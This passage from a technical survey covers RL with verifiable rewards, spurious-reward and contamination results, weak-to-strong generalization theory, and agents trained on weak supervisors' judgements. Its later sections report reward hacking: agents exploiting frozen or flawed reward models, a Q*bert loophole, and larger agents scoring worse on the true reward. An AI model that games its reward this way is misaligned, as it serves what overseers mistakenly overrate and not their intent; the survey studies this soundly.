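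With hundreds of attempts, a model might guess a numerical answer correctly. Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to the hardest problems it had solved in one dataset. For 24 of the 25 problems, at least one solution had valid reasoning. Guessing also can't explain the results for code, where a program has to pass every test. Yue and colleagues also found that the trained model's solutions were among the base model's more likely outputs, though they tested this on only two problems.

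Yue and colleagues conclude that current RLVR models get their abilities from the base model and cannot exceed it. They found that distillation, in which a model learns from solutions written by a stronger one, did raise pass@k at every $k$ they tested. They leave open whether longer training, better exploration or interaction with an environment would let reinforcement learning do the same.

Researchers on the ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning) project report evidence that reinforcement learning can teach a model to solve problems that its base model can't. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for much longer than usual, including on unfamiliar kinds of reasoning task. On many tasks, the trained model succeeded every time, while the base model never produced a correct solution no matter how many times they sampled it. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning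 with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, also argue that the training improves reasoning. As Rahman and colleagues summarise their argument, however, the training does so only if the base model already has suitable prior knowledge.

### New solutions from old skills

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) brings the two sides closer by tracking which problems a model could solve as training progressed. The model became able to solve some problems that it had failed in all 256 attempts, but it could no longer solve others, and the losses increasingly cancelled the gains. Training only on problems with no successes in eight attempts raised pass@256 above the base model's, whereas training on easier problems could lower it. Overall pass@k can therefore fall even when the model becomes able to solve some problems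 it couldn't before.

The losses seem to come from rewarding whatever the model already does most often. According to *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026), RLVR helps when a model's most common answer to a problem is correct, but it can remove the correct answer when that answer is one of the rarer ones.

Failing 256 times doesn't prove that the base model can't solve a problem. A model with a 0.1% chance of success per attempt will fail all 256 times about 77% of the time. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) explains why such small chances are common in long problems. If a solution needs 20 steps and the model gets each one right 70% of the time, it succeeds about once in 1,250 attempts. If training on easier problems raises the success rate for each step to 95%, the model solves the whole problem 36% of the time. In a test of a few hundred attempts, it would seem to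 have gained a new ability, although it could already do each step most of the time.

This could account for much of what ProRL found without any new concepts, but it doesn't show that no new concepts formed. It also means that whether reinforcement learning elicits or creates an ability depends partly on whether we consider the complete solution, which is new to the model, or its steps, which are not. The model still can't learn from a problem on which every attempt fails, because those attempts provide no signal. A curriculum that moves from easier problems to harder ones may get around this, and *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that it can take a model beyond what its base model can do.

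### Gains from uninformative rewards

If the reward carries no information about the right answer, any improvement must come from something else. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used five kinds of reward to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which initially scored 49.4% on MATH-500.

| Reward given for | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own majority answer | 27.1 |
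| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing (a coin toss) | 21.4 |
| Putting any answer in the requested box | 13.8 |

Rewards that ignored correctness or favoured wrong answers usually did little to improve Llama and OLMo models, and sometimes made them worse. Every model family received the same rewards, so the difference between families must come from what the models had learned earlier.

Shao and colleagues point to Qwen2.5-Math's tendency to write Python code as part of its reasoning, although it can't run the code. Before training, about 65% of its answers contained code. Those answers were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers without code. Training raised the share with code to over 90%, even with uninformative rewards. But if the two accuracies had stayed the same, using code in every answer would have raised overall accuracy only to 60.9%, a gain of 11.5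 points. Something else must have contributed to the 21.4-point gain from coin-toss rewards.

In the revised version of their paper, Shao and colleagues explain how random rewards can strengthen a model's existing habits. GRPO stops rewarding a change in a token's probability once it exceeds a set proportion, often 20%. A token with a probability of 10% reaches that limit at 12%. A token at 90% would reach it at 108%, which is impossible. Random rewards push both probabilities up and down, but the limit blocks increases only for the rarer token, so over many updates the model does more of what it already did most often.

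Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, offer another explanation, which is that the model had already seen the test problems. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. It completed the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the right answer to 53.6% of these unfinished problems. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a benchmark released after the Qwen model, Qwen's completion rate fell to zero.

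Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have memorised. On these, correct rewards produced steady gains, random rewards gave no reliable improvement, and rewarding wrong answers quickly damaged the model. Shao and colleagues found a similar pattern on problems from a 2025 competition, written after the models' training data ended. Correct rewards had a clear advantage, while the other rewards changed accuracy by −0.4 to 4.5 points.

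Part of the gain may not reflect mathematical ability. Wu and colleagues found that the standard chat format lowered the Qwen base model's starting score, and that much of the apparent gain only restored the score it had without the format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue more generally that a trained model should at least beat its base model with ordinary prompting. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up by Shao's team, reports that an irrelevant prompt improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 19.4% over the default prompt, with no training.

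The dispute is still open. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) lists three competing explanations: the bias from GRPO's limit, contaminated tests, and the model's general strength in mathematics. Some of the evidence for contamination also assumes much of what is in dispute. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) traces memorised answers to particular layers of the network, but it counts as leaked every question that the model got wrong before training and right afterwards.

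Under all three explanations, however, the model uses something it had before the first reward, whether a habit of writing code, a memorised answer or a general skill in mathematics. Uninformative rewards can therefore be a form of elicitation.

The contamination result weakens some of the evidence from Rahman and colleagues, since Qwen's tolerance of wrong rewards in mathematics may be partly due to memorization. Contamination is less of a concern for their Llama experiment. Mathematical web pages may also contain benchmark problems, but if leaked answers had caused the improvement, the further pretrained model that learned only from solutions should have improved about as much.

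### Why these successes don't carry over to an untrained network

Rahman and colleagues could not use their smallest models on graph puzzles because those models failed all 16 attempts, which left nothing to reward. They switched to models with seven and eight billion parameters. A network with random weights would be much further from earning a reward, because it would have to produce readable text before it could produce a correct answer. Rahman and colleagues also filtered for problems that a model sometimes solves, which already selects for abilities from earlier training.

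So when a pretrained model improves with a mostly wrong answer key, or with no key, we can infer little about how a model without pretraining would do. The pretrained model may need the reward only to favour one of its existing behaviours. An answer key that is 30% correct can be enough for that, but it may not be enough to teach a model a new distinction from scratch. Even Llama, which was pretrained on trillions of tokens, mostly failed to learn from weak rewards until it had better preparation.

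These experiments use language tasks, where random attempts almost never earn a reward, so they also don't show that an untrained model must always fail. In a game, random moves sometimes win, so an agent with no pretraining can at least begin to learn.

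## Can a student with no pretraining outdo its supervisor?

A student with no pretraining can outdo its supervisor if the supervisor's mistakes are random enough to average out. Suppose several people answer the same yes-or-no questions, and each is right 60% of the time, independently of the others. Someone who doesn't understand the questions can take the majority answer of three people and be right 64.8% of the time, or of eleven people and be right about 75% of the time.

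A student model usually sees only one label per question, so it can't take a majority vote on each question. But networks tend to give similar answers to similar inputs. Suppose a network has to give the same answer to eleven similar questions, all eleven have the same right answer, and each label has an independent 60% chance of being right. The network fits the labels best by giving the majority answer, which will be right about 75% of the time. The student must also be kept from memorising each label separately, for example by using a small network, a penalty on large weights or a short training run.

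Averaging fails when the labellers share their mistakes, and it can lower accuracy. Suppose each labeller is right 80% of the time on half of the questions but only 40% of the time on the other half, because of a common misconception. Each labeller scores 60% overall. The majority vote of a very large group is right on nearly all of the first half and wrong on nearly all of the second, so it scores about 50%. The students that Burns and colleagues trained likewise removed random errors but kept systematic ones.

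A single supervisor's errors can also average out, even though a trained network makes the same mistakes every time. If those mistakes depend on something the student can't detect or is slow to learn, they are effectively random for the student.

Students also beat their teachers in some older self-training experiments, including those by Furlanello and colleagues (2018) and Xie and colleagues (2020). But those students got correct labels too, either directly or through a teacher that had already learned the right answers to the same examples. So these experiments don't show what a student can do with flawed labels alone.

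### A chess model that beat its teachers

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested averaging on chess in *Transcendence*. They use "transcendence" to mean that a model trained to imitate a group of experts outperforms the best of them. Their data was about a billion games from 2023 on Lichess, a public chess server. They trained each model from scratch on games by players rated below 1000, 1300 or 1500.

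The models were 50-million-parameter transformers, the kind of network used for language models. They learned to predict the next character in the written record of a chess game. They never saw a board, the rules or the players' ratings, and apart from the recorded result, nothing in the data indicated which moves were good. The team estimated each model's rating from 300 games against the chess program Stockfish, set to three levels. A model lost if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

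The model trained on players rated up to 1000 reached a rating of about 1450 to 1500, and the model trained on players rated up to 1300 reached about 1500. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass those players.

Imitation alone would not have produced these gains. If $f_i(y \mid x)$ is the probability that player $i$ makes move $y$ in position $x$, a perfect imitator of $k$ players chooses its moves with probability

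$$\bar f(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} f_i(y \mid x)$$

In the theory, every player is equally likely to supply the move in any position. The imitator's expected result is then the average of the players' results, so it can't be better than the best player's.

The improvement came from lowering the *temperature*, a setting that controls how strongly a model favours its most probable outputs. Suppose the players find the best move 50% of the time and play each of five bad moves 10% of the time. At a temperature of 1, a model that imitates them also finds the best move 50% of the time. In the usual method, a temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities and rescales them, which raises the best move to 83%. Near zero, the model plays the best move every time. But if the players make the same bad move 55% of the time and the best move 45%, a model with a temperature near zero plays the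 bad move every time.

Zhang and colleagues prove that a low enough temperature produces transcendence exactly when always choosing the most probable move would beat the best player. This can happen even when most of the players don't know the right move. For example, suppose one of three players always finds the right move in endgames, while the other two choose at random among 30 legal moves. Averaged over the three players, the right move has a probability of about 36%, compared with about 2% for each other move. If each player is the expert in a different part of the game, the model can combine their strengths and beat all three.

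The team compared temperatures using positions from 100 games played by the model with a limit of 1000. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 22.6% to 29.6%. It raised the model's average chance of winning, as estimated by Stockfish, only from 37.8% to 40.0%. The gains were concentrated in a few positions, as one would expect if the main benefit was avoiding occasional blunders.

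### Did the third model fail because its teachers were too alike?

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the third model failed because stronger players choose more similar moves. They think a player rated 1000 plays roughly like one rated 1500 with random errors added, but that the same isn't true of players rated 1500 and 2000. They predicted that players' moves would vary less as the rating limit rose, and found that they did in positions that occurred more than 100 times in a sample of a million games.

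This is suggestive, but it compares only three datasets, and most middlegame positions are too rare to be included. The theory is also not quite about the variety of moves, since players could choose very different moves and still often make the same blunder. The ratings fit another explanation too. The first two models both ended up near 1500 despite their different limits, so perhaps a model of this size that reads only lists of moves can't play much better than that.

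In a simpler test, the team controlled diversity directly by creating five artificial experts, each made by adding random noise to a correct rule for sorting inputs into ten classes. They then trained a linear model on 10,000 examples, each labelled by one expert chosen at random. The model beat the best expert when the experts' rules were varied enough and the temperature was low. It had no pretraining and almost no capacity to form concepts, so this is a clear example of improvement by averaging.

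The chess models had no earlier training stage, but they did form concepts. Training them to predict the next character in a vast number of games is much like pretraining a language model. The team mapped one model's internal representations and found that it distinguished positions by who was winning. Averaging the players' choices depends on representations of this kind, because almost every position after about the fifteenth move is new, and the model can only pool choices across different positions if it represents them as similar. The experiment therefore shows that a student can learn useful concepts from its supervisors' flawed play, not that it can do without concepts.

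Zhang and colleagues also say that a model's ability to remove errors is not evidence that it can find solutions beyond any human expert. In their theory, the right move must already be the most probable choice when averaged across the players.

### Gains from a wider network

Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably*, show that a student can outdo a single supervisor just by being larger. Both are two-layer networks. The first layer computes fixed random features of the input, and training adjusts only the second, which takes a weighted sum of those features. The student has many more features than the supervisor.

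The supervisor learns from unlimited correct labels, so its errors come only from having too few features. It can't build exactly the right pattern from them, so its answers also contain unwanted patterns. The student starts with its weights at zero and learns only from the supervisor's answers. It has enough features to represent the patterns separately, and it learns simple patterns faster than complicated ones. Its training stops early.

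For example, suppose the right pattern has a size of 1 and we measure error by squaring, so a network that always answers zero has an error of 1. The supervisor's answers contain 0.9 of the right pattern, plus unwanted patterns with a total squared size of 0.09, so its error is 0.1² + 0.09 = 0.1. If the student learns the right pattern 100 times faster than the unwanted ones, then when it has learned 99% of what the supervisor's answers contain of the right pattern, it has learned only about 4.5% of the unwanted ones. Its error is then about 0.012. If it trains for 100 times as long, it also learns 99% of the unwanted patterns, and its error rises to 0.098.

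No stopping time would bring the error below 0.01. The supervisor's labels contain the right pattern at a size of 0.9, and the student has no evidence that it should be 1. Here 0.01 is the square of the supervisor's error, and Medvedev and colleagues prove a general limit of the same form:

$$L_{\text{student}} \ge \tfrac{3}{4}\, L_{\text{supervisor}}^2$$

If the supervisor's error is 0.1, the student's must be at least 0.0075, so it can be at most about 13 times smaller. If the supervisor's error is 0.5, the student's must be at least 0.19, which is less than three times smaller. In this theory, the worse the supervisor, the smaller the proportion of its error that the student can eliminate.

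### Bias and variance

In *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, Oliveira and Paquette (2026) explain the role of early stopping by splitting the student's error into two parts. They imagine repeating the experiment with many supervisors, each with its own random features. The *bias* is the error of the resulting students' average, and the *variance* measures how much individual students differ from that average. As training continues, the bias falls and the variance rises, so the best time to stop is partway through training.

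In the example above, a second supervisor would underestimate the right pattern by about the same amount but would have different unwanted patterns. Averaging the answers of many such supervisors would remove most of the unwanted patterns. Early stopping gives the student much of this benefit with only one supervisor.

*On the Emergence of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), by Xu, Yao and colleagues, also explains the effect through bias and variance. As Yao and colleagues summarise it, the student improves by approximating a posterior mean, roughly the average over all plausible supervisors, weighted by how plausible each one is.

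Oliveira and Paquette also work out when the student can reach the quadratic limit. Their inputs are points on a sphere in $d$ dimensions, and they rank patterns by degree, as with polynomials. A degree-1 pattern rises steadily in one direction, and higher-degree patterns have more complicated shapes. With ReLU units, a standard component of neural networks, each added degree multiplies the time needed to learn a pattern by about $d$. If $d = 100$, a degree-4 pattern takes about 10,000 times as long to learn as a degree-2 pattern. This preference for simple patterns comes from the architecture and the inputs, and it exists before any training.

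The supervisor needs many more than $d^k$ units to do much better than always answering zero on a target of degree $k$. If $d = 100$ and the target has degree 2, a supervisor with a million units has an error of about 1/100. A student that stops training at the right time has an error of about 1/10,000, ignoring constants. If the supervisor has far fewer than 10,000 units, its labels contain almost none of the target, and the student can't recover it.

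When the target contains patterns of several degrees, the student may do less well because the best time to stop training may differ between patterns. If training stops early, the student misses the complicated patterns, but if it continues longer, the student learns more of the supervisor's errors.

These results assume an infinitely wide student and rely on formulas that approximate the errors of large random networks. Oliveira and Paquette have not proved that the formulas hold for ReLU networks, but their simulations closely match the formulas.

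### Learning what the supervisor can't represent

A student can sometimes learn a feature that its supervisor cannot use. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) proves this for convolutional networks, which apply the same filters to every patch of an image. The supervisor is a linear network trained on correct labels, and the student is a two-layer ReLU network that starts with small random weights.

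Each example in the artificial data has three patches. Two contain signals about the class, which can be easy or hard, and the third contains noise. A hard signal can appear with either a positive or a negative sign in the same class, so its effects cancel out in the linear supervisor. On examples with only hard signals, the supervisor can do no better than guessing. The student can represent hard signals because separate filters can detect the positive and negative versions.

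The student learns the hard signals from examples that contain both easy and hard signals, which the supervisor labels correctly by using the easy one. In Oh and colleagues' simulation, 40% of the examples had only easy signals, 30% had only hard ones and 30% had both. Almost all the labels on the mixed examples should be right, and about half of those on the hard-only examples, so about 75% of the examples with a hard signal have correct labels. That is enough for the student to learn what the signal means.

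The supervisor's accuracy in this simulation was 85.1%. The results for the student depended on how many weak labels it had.

| Weak labels | Result |
|---|---|
| 75 | The student fitted every label but did about as well as the supervisor on new examples |
| 2,000 | The student ended up more accurate than the supervisor |
| 20,000 | The student became almost perfect early in training, then got worse |

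With 75 labels, the student mainly memorised noise. With 2,000, it still memorised noise to fit the wrong labels, but it also learned the hard signals well enough to use them on new examples. With 20,000, it learned the signals before it memorised the noise, so it briefly gave the right answer even where its training label was wrong.

Oh and colleagues offer an intuitive explanation for the later decline but don't prove it. Once the student fits the correct labels, they have little further effect on training. The wrong labels still produce large errors, so further updates mostly fit the student to those labels, and it starts to forget the hard signals.

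The team then tried a more realistic task with MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Each image combined two digits that were both odd or both even, and the network had to classify the pair as odd or even. To create hard signals, the team dimmed digits 4 through 9 to 2% of their normal brightness. They also replaced the border around each digit with random noise. The supervisor was a small network trained on 500 correct labels, and the student was a larger convolutional network.

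| Weak labels | Supervisor | Student |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 86.1% | 84.6% |
| 1,000 | 85.9% | 88.3% |
| 1,500 | 86.4% | 88.5% |
| 2,000 | 86.7% | 87.4% |
| 2,500 | 85.9% | 86.6% |

The gain rises and then falls, as the theory predicts, but it is small. Each figure is an average of five runs, and the standard deviation of the students' accuracy across runs was 1.2 to 4.0 points. Only the gain with 1,000 labels is clearly larger than the noise. The experiment shows that the effect can occur on real images without pretraining, though only after the team altered the images to fit the theory.

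The random-feature student only filtered out its supervisor's errors, but this one also learned a feature that the supervisor could not use at all, because that feature often appeared together with one the supervisor could use. Weak labels can therefore teach a student a feature its supervisor cannot use, provided that the student's architecture can represent the feature and enough examples pair it with one the supervisor can use.

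### Making up for a badly trained supervisor

Moniri and Hassani give an example in which a student outdoes its supervisor without pretrained concepts. Both are linear models with the same features. The supervisor learns from correct answers with noise added, and its penalty on large weights is too small, so its weights contain too much noise. The student's own penalty then shrinks those weights.

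Suppose the true weights have a total squared size of 1, and the supervisor's weights equal the true ones plus noise with a squared size of 0.5, so the supervisor's error is 0.5. A student with unlimited weak labels and a suitable penalty learns two-thirds of each of the supervisor's weights. Underestimating the true weights adds (1/3)² ≈ 0.11 to its error, but the error from noise falls to (2/3)² × 0.5 ≈ 0.22. The student's total error is therefore about 0.33.

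Moniri and Hassani prove that a student of this kind can outdo its supervisor only if the supervisor's penalty was below the best value. In that case, a student with more examples than features can always do better by using a small penalty. A student with fewer examples than features needs a penalty within a certain range, and in some cases no penalty works.

We can't infer anything about the student's concepts from a gain of this kind, because the supervisor could have made the same improvement with a better penalty. An experiment with a poorly tuned supervisor could therefore show weak-to-strong generalization even if the student had no relevant concepts to elicit.

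### Is pretraining necessary?

Yao and colleagues conclude that pretraining is "fundamentally necessary" for weak-to-strong generalization, while Medvedev and colleagues prove that it can occur in networks with no pretraining. Both results can be correct because they depend on different assumptions.

Yao and colleagues adapt an impossibility result that applies only when the target has no linear or quadratic trend and the number of examples grows only in proportion to the number of dimensions. Under these conditions, a randomly initialized student fails even with correct labels, so there is no gap for weak labels to recover. The result does not show that a student able to learn the task from correct labels needs pretraining to correct its supervisor's errors.

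Each of the theories in which a student with no pretraining outdoes its supervisor avoids at least one of these conditions. Moniri and Hassani's linear model has a linear target, which a student can detect from any starting point. The hard signals in Oh and colleagues' data cancel out in a linear model, but they leave a quadratic trend, because squaring a signal removes its sign. In the random-feature theories, the target may have no linear or quadratic trend, as with a degree-4 pattern, but both networks have unlimited data and the supervisor needs an enormous number of units. For a degree-4 target in 100 dimensions, it would need far more than 100 million.

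Yao and colleagues accept most of this in an appendix, where they list several theories in which the effect occurs without pretraining and say that their own claim is about large language models. But their theorem is not about language models either, so that claim rests mainly on their experiments with checkpoints. In those experiments, students from very early checkpoints failed, and checkpoints where a linear probe did better with correct labels generally produced better students. The early students may therefore have failed because they could learn little from any labels, rather than because they had special difficulty correcting a supervisor's errors.

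A student with no pretraining therefore needs some other reason to learn the truth more easily than its supervisor's errors. In these theories, the reason is that the errors are random, that they are more complicated than the truth, or that the student's architecture can represent something its supervisor's can't. It is doubtful how far these reasons apply to the judgements people want from a language model. The truth of a statement isn't obviously a simple pattern in its letters, and a person's mistakes about it may be no more complicated than the truth. Pretraining could make the difference between true and false statements simple for the model even if it isn't simple in the text.

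Pretraining might also allow larger gains. Medvedev and colleagues note an exception to their quadratic limit for students fine-tuned from a pretrained start. In the earlier example, a student that starts at zero can learn the right pattern only at the size it has in the labels, 0.9. A student that already had the pattern at full size could stop training before the labels pulled it down to 0.9.

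## What happens when an agent learns from scratch with a weak supervisor's judgement as its reward?

A reinforcement learning agent chooses the behaviour its supervisor judges, whereas a student trained on labels learns from inputs someone else chose. This makes a supervisor's mistakes more dangerous, because training moves the agent towards whatever the supervisor overrates. Agents with no pretraining have often outperformed the people or programs they learned from, but in most of these cases the supervisor could tell good performances from bad ones. There is much less evidence that an agent can surpass its supervisor's judgement of what is good.

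### Choosing what the supervisor judges

Suppose a supervisor scores an agent's plans. Plan A has a true value of 8, and the supervisor gives it 8. Plan B has a true value of 3, but it looks impressive, so the supervisor gives it 9. An agent that can find only plan A achieves 8. A more capable agent finds both plans, chooses B for its higher score, and achieves 3.

The same error does less harm to a student trained on labels. If the supervisor badly overrates one plan in a thousand, a student that copies the supervisor perfectly makes that mistake on about 0.1% of plans, but an agent rewarded by the supervisor's judgement can use such a plan every time once it finds one.

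Even random errors can mislead an agent. Suppose that besides plan A there are many inferior plans, each with a true value of 3. The supervisor scores each of these with a random, normally distributed error that averages zero and has a standard deviation of 2. With 10 inferior plans, the highest score among them averages about 6.1, and the agent usually chooses plan A. With 1,000, it averages about 9.5, and the agent almost always chooses an inferior plan.

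This example assumes the supervisor gives a plan the same score every time. If the error changes each time, the agent's average reward for a plan approaches the plan's true value. A reward model that scores similar plans alike can also average out random errors, much as a student trained on labels does.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes the problem with a learned reward made of two parts:

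$$r = \alpha q + (1-\alpha)s$$

Here $q$ is how likely an output is to be acceptable, $s$ is a feature that raters reward although it doesn't make outputs acceptable, and $\alpha$ is the reward's weight on $q$. If $\alpha$ is 0.7, an output with $q$ = 0.9 and $s$ = 0.1 gets a reward of 0.66, while one with $q$ = 0.6 and $s$ = 1 gets 0.72. Training then favours the worse output, even though most of the reward's weight is on $q$. The paper also constructs a case in which training lowers the share of acceptable outputs even though the reward looked predictive before training.

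### Learning from human comparisons

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained agents from random starting weights using an early form of RLHF. People watched two clips of an agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and chose the better one. A reward model learned to predict their choices with the formula

$$P(\text{clip 1 preferred}) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}$$

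where $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the total rewards the model assigns to the clips. If $R_1$ is 2 higher than $R_2$, for example, the formula gives a probability of 88%. The agent trained on the model's rewards while people went on comparing clips of its latest behaviour.

On eight simulated robot tasks, 700 human comparisons were enough to train agents that nearly matched those trained on the tasks' true rewards. On seven Atari video games, with 5,500 human comparisons each, the agents improved substantially on most of them but often did worse than agents trained on the game's score. People took three to five seconds per comparison and judged less than 1% of what the agents did.

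A one-legged robot also learned to do repeated backflips from 900 comparisons, which the researchers made in less than an hour. A person would find it hard to control the robot's joints well enough to demonstrate a backflip, but much easier to judge which of two clips looks more like one. The agent could learn to control the joints by practising.

In the racing game Enduro, an agent trained on human comparisons did better than one trained with the same algorithm on the game's score. An agent driving at random rarely passes another car, so the score gave the second agent little to learn from. The human judges rewarded any progress towards passing, so their judgements departed from the score but helped the first agent explore.

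Exploration can also limit what an agent learns from a good judge. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) replaced the human judge with a program that compared clips by their true scores. Without demonstrations, agents made no progress on Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye. Random play rarely achieves anything in these two games, so the program had almost no good clips to choose.

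On Pong, by contrast, an agent trained without demonstrations scored about 19, while the expert game tester who recorded demonstrations for the project averaged −8. On Enduro, the agent scored about 1,600 and the tester 641. Both agents outscored the tester, but they were judged by a program with no errors in the score.

### When the judge's mistakes become the goal

Problems appeared when people stopped judging new behaviour. Christiano and colleagues tried collecting all the human comparisons at the start of training, so the reward model learned only from clips of early play. On Pong, some agents then learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, so they played endless rallies.

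Ibarz and colleagues trained new agents on frozen reward models from successful training runs. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents did much worse than agents whose reward model had kept learning. As training went on, the new agents' predicted reward rose while their actual score collapsed. The project's main method also gave agents expert demonstrations, so the experiment is less informative about agents with no human data.

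Continued judging fixed this because the judge could mark down a loophole once the agent began to use it often. But continued judging corrects only the reward model's errors, where the model predicts a high score for something the supervisor would dislike. If the supervisor itself overrates plan B, it will give plan B another 9 when it sees it again.

Ibarz and colleagues saw something like this with human judges who compared clips throughout training. In Pong and Breakout, the judges prioritised hitting the ball over scoring points. Under the resulting reward model, the agent could sometimes gain reward by dropping the ball, because the restart offered an easy hit. In Montezuma's Revenge, the judges penalised deaths, although the game's score does not, and the agent became passive.

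The judges also made random mistakes in about 5–10% of comparisons. Adding mistakes at these rates to the program's judgements had a small effect in most games, but a large one in Montezuma's Revenge. As with students trained on labels, random errors mostly did little harm, but the agent learned the consistent ones. These judges were wrong only if the game's score is the right standard, and a person may reasonably care about staying alive.

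### How ranking makes extrapolation possible

An agent can also learn a reward from demonstrations. Traditional methods look for a reward that makes the demonstrations seem nearly optimal, so poor demonstrations tend to produce a poor agent. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) introduced T-REX, a method that instead looks for a reward that explains why some demonstrations are better than others.

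For example, suppose a robot covers 1, 2 and 3 metres in three demonstrations, and a supervisor ranks them in that order from worst to best. A reward of one point per metre fits the ranking. An agent trained on that reward might learn to cover 10 metres, although nobody has shown it how.

The ranking may also fit a different reward. If the robot stayed upright for 10, 20 and 30 seconds in the three demonstrations, a reward of one point per second upright would explain the order equally well, and an agent trained on it might just stand still. A fourth demonstration, in which the robot stands still for 40 seconds and the supervisor ranks it last, would rule out that reward. Bad demonstrations are useful if the supervisor knows they are bad.

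For each of eight Atari games, the team recorded partly trained agents playing 12 times and ranked the recordings by their true scores. The reward model learned from short excerpts with the score hidden, and a new agent trained on its rewards. In a further test, crowd workers compared the recordings, and the team used the majority answer of six workers for each pair.

| Game | Best demonstration | Agent, correct ranking | Crowd answers that were correct | Agent, crowd answers |
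|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 63% | 3,457 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 88% | 253 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 59% | 0 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 78% | 3 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | 80% | −13 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 76% | 66,082 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 80% | 655 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 85% | 1,005 |

Agents beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games when the rankings were correct. Each figure comes from the best of three training runs, so it somewhat overstates typical performance. The supervisor in these runs ranked the demonstrations correctly and was weak only in that the demonstrations themselves were poor.

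The crowd workers' judgement was weaker, but agents still beat the best demonstration in five games. On Beam Rider, the reward model learned from 54 comparisons, only about 34 of them correct, yet the agent scored more than twice as much as the best demonstration. The agent may have outdone its supervisors' judgement if the workers' mistakes were random enough to average out, but a high score doesn't prove that the learned reward was accurate.

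In Q*bert, the reward model's predictions were poor even with the correct ranking, but the agent happened to find a repeatable way to score points that none of the demonstrations contained, which was to lure an enemy off the edge of the board. The agent's exploration seems to have contributed more to its success than the supervisor's ranking did.

On Pong, even with the correct ranking of the demonstrations, the reward model learned to reward long games without a clear winner. The agent's small gain over the best demonstration is therefore weak evidence that it had learned what the ranking measured.

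The team also tested recordings of novice human players, ranked by true score. Agents beat the best recording in three of five games, scoring about 20,000 against 4,210 in Video Pinball. They failed in Montezuma's Revenge and Ms Pacman, which require navigating a maze and balancing several aims.

### Rankings without a judge

Later that year, Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, introduced D-REX, which produces the ranking automatically. They trained a network to imitate a demonstrator, then replaced a growing share of the network's actions with random ones. They ranked the results from fewest random actions to most, assuming that more random actions meant worse performance. Agents trained on the learned reward beat the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks, although the Q*bert agent did so by exploiting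 a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points.

In these experiments, the information about what was good came from the assumption that the demonstrator did better than chance, not from anyone's judgement. Like the chess model that beat its teachers, the agent could improve by removing occasional mistakes, but it could also exceed the demonstrator by pursuing the learned reward further.

A demonstrator's consistent bad habits are harder to remove this way. If a demonstrator always took a pointless detour, the detour would become rarer as random actions increased, so the ranking would favor detours. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) adds that more noise may not steadily worsen performance in complex tasks, and that a fixed learned reward may be unreliable in situations the demonstrations don't cover.

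Brown and colleagues also prove a condition under which an agent must outperform the demonstrations:

$$J^* - J_{\text{demo}} > \epsilon_\Phi + \frac{2\,\epsilon_{\max}}{1-\gamma}$$

$J^*$ is the best possible total reward, and $J_{\text{demo}}$ is the demonstrations' average total reward. The first term on the right, $\epsilon_\Phi$, measures how far the agent's behaviour is from the best behaviour. In the second term, $\epsilon_{\max}$ is the learned reward's largest error in any situation, and $\gamma$ sets the weight given to later rewards.

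If $\gamma$ is 0.99, the largest error is 0.01 and $\epsilon_\Phi$ is close to zero, the right side is about 2. If the best possible total is 100, the agent is then guaranteed to outperform demonstrations that average 97, but not ones that average 99. The guarantee therefore requires a more accurate reward when the demonstrations are better.

The condition depends on the reward's largest error rather than its average error. A reward that is accurate almost everywhere but badly overrates a single situation gives no guarantee, because the agent might learn to reach that situation.

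In the same paper, Brown and colleagues calculate how quickly comparisons narrow down the possible rewards. If the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, each random comparison rules out half of the remaining possibilities on average, so seven comparisons rule out about 99%. This assumes the comparisons are correct. If the learner treated a wrong one as certain, it would rule out the true reward.

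### More capable agents can do worse

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested whether more capable agents exploit a flawed reward more. They built nine flawed rewards for four simulations: road traffic, a pandemic, blood glucose control and the Atari game Riverraid. They trained agents on each flawed reward and measured the results with the reward they considered the true one. They increased the size of the agents' networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the simulation.

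For five of the nine rewards, larger agents eventually did worse on the true reward. In four of these cases, the true reward fell abruptly once the network passed a certain size.

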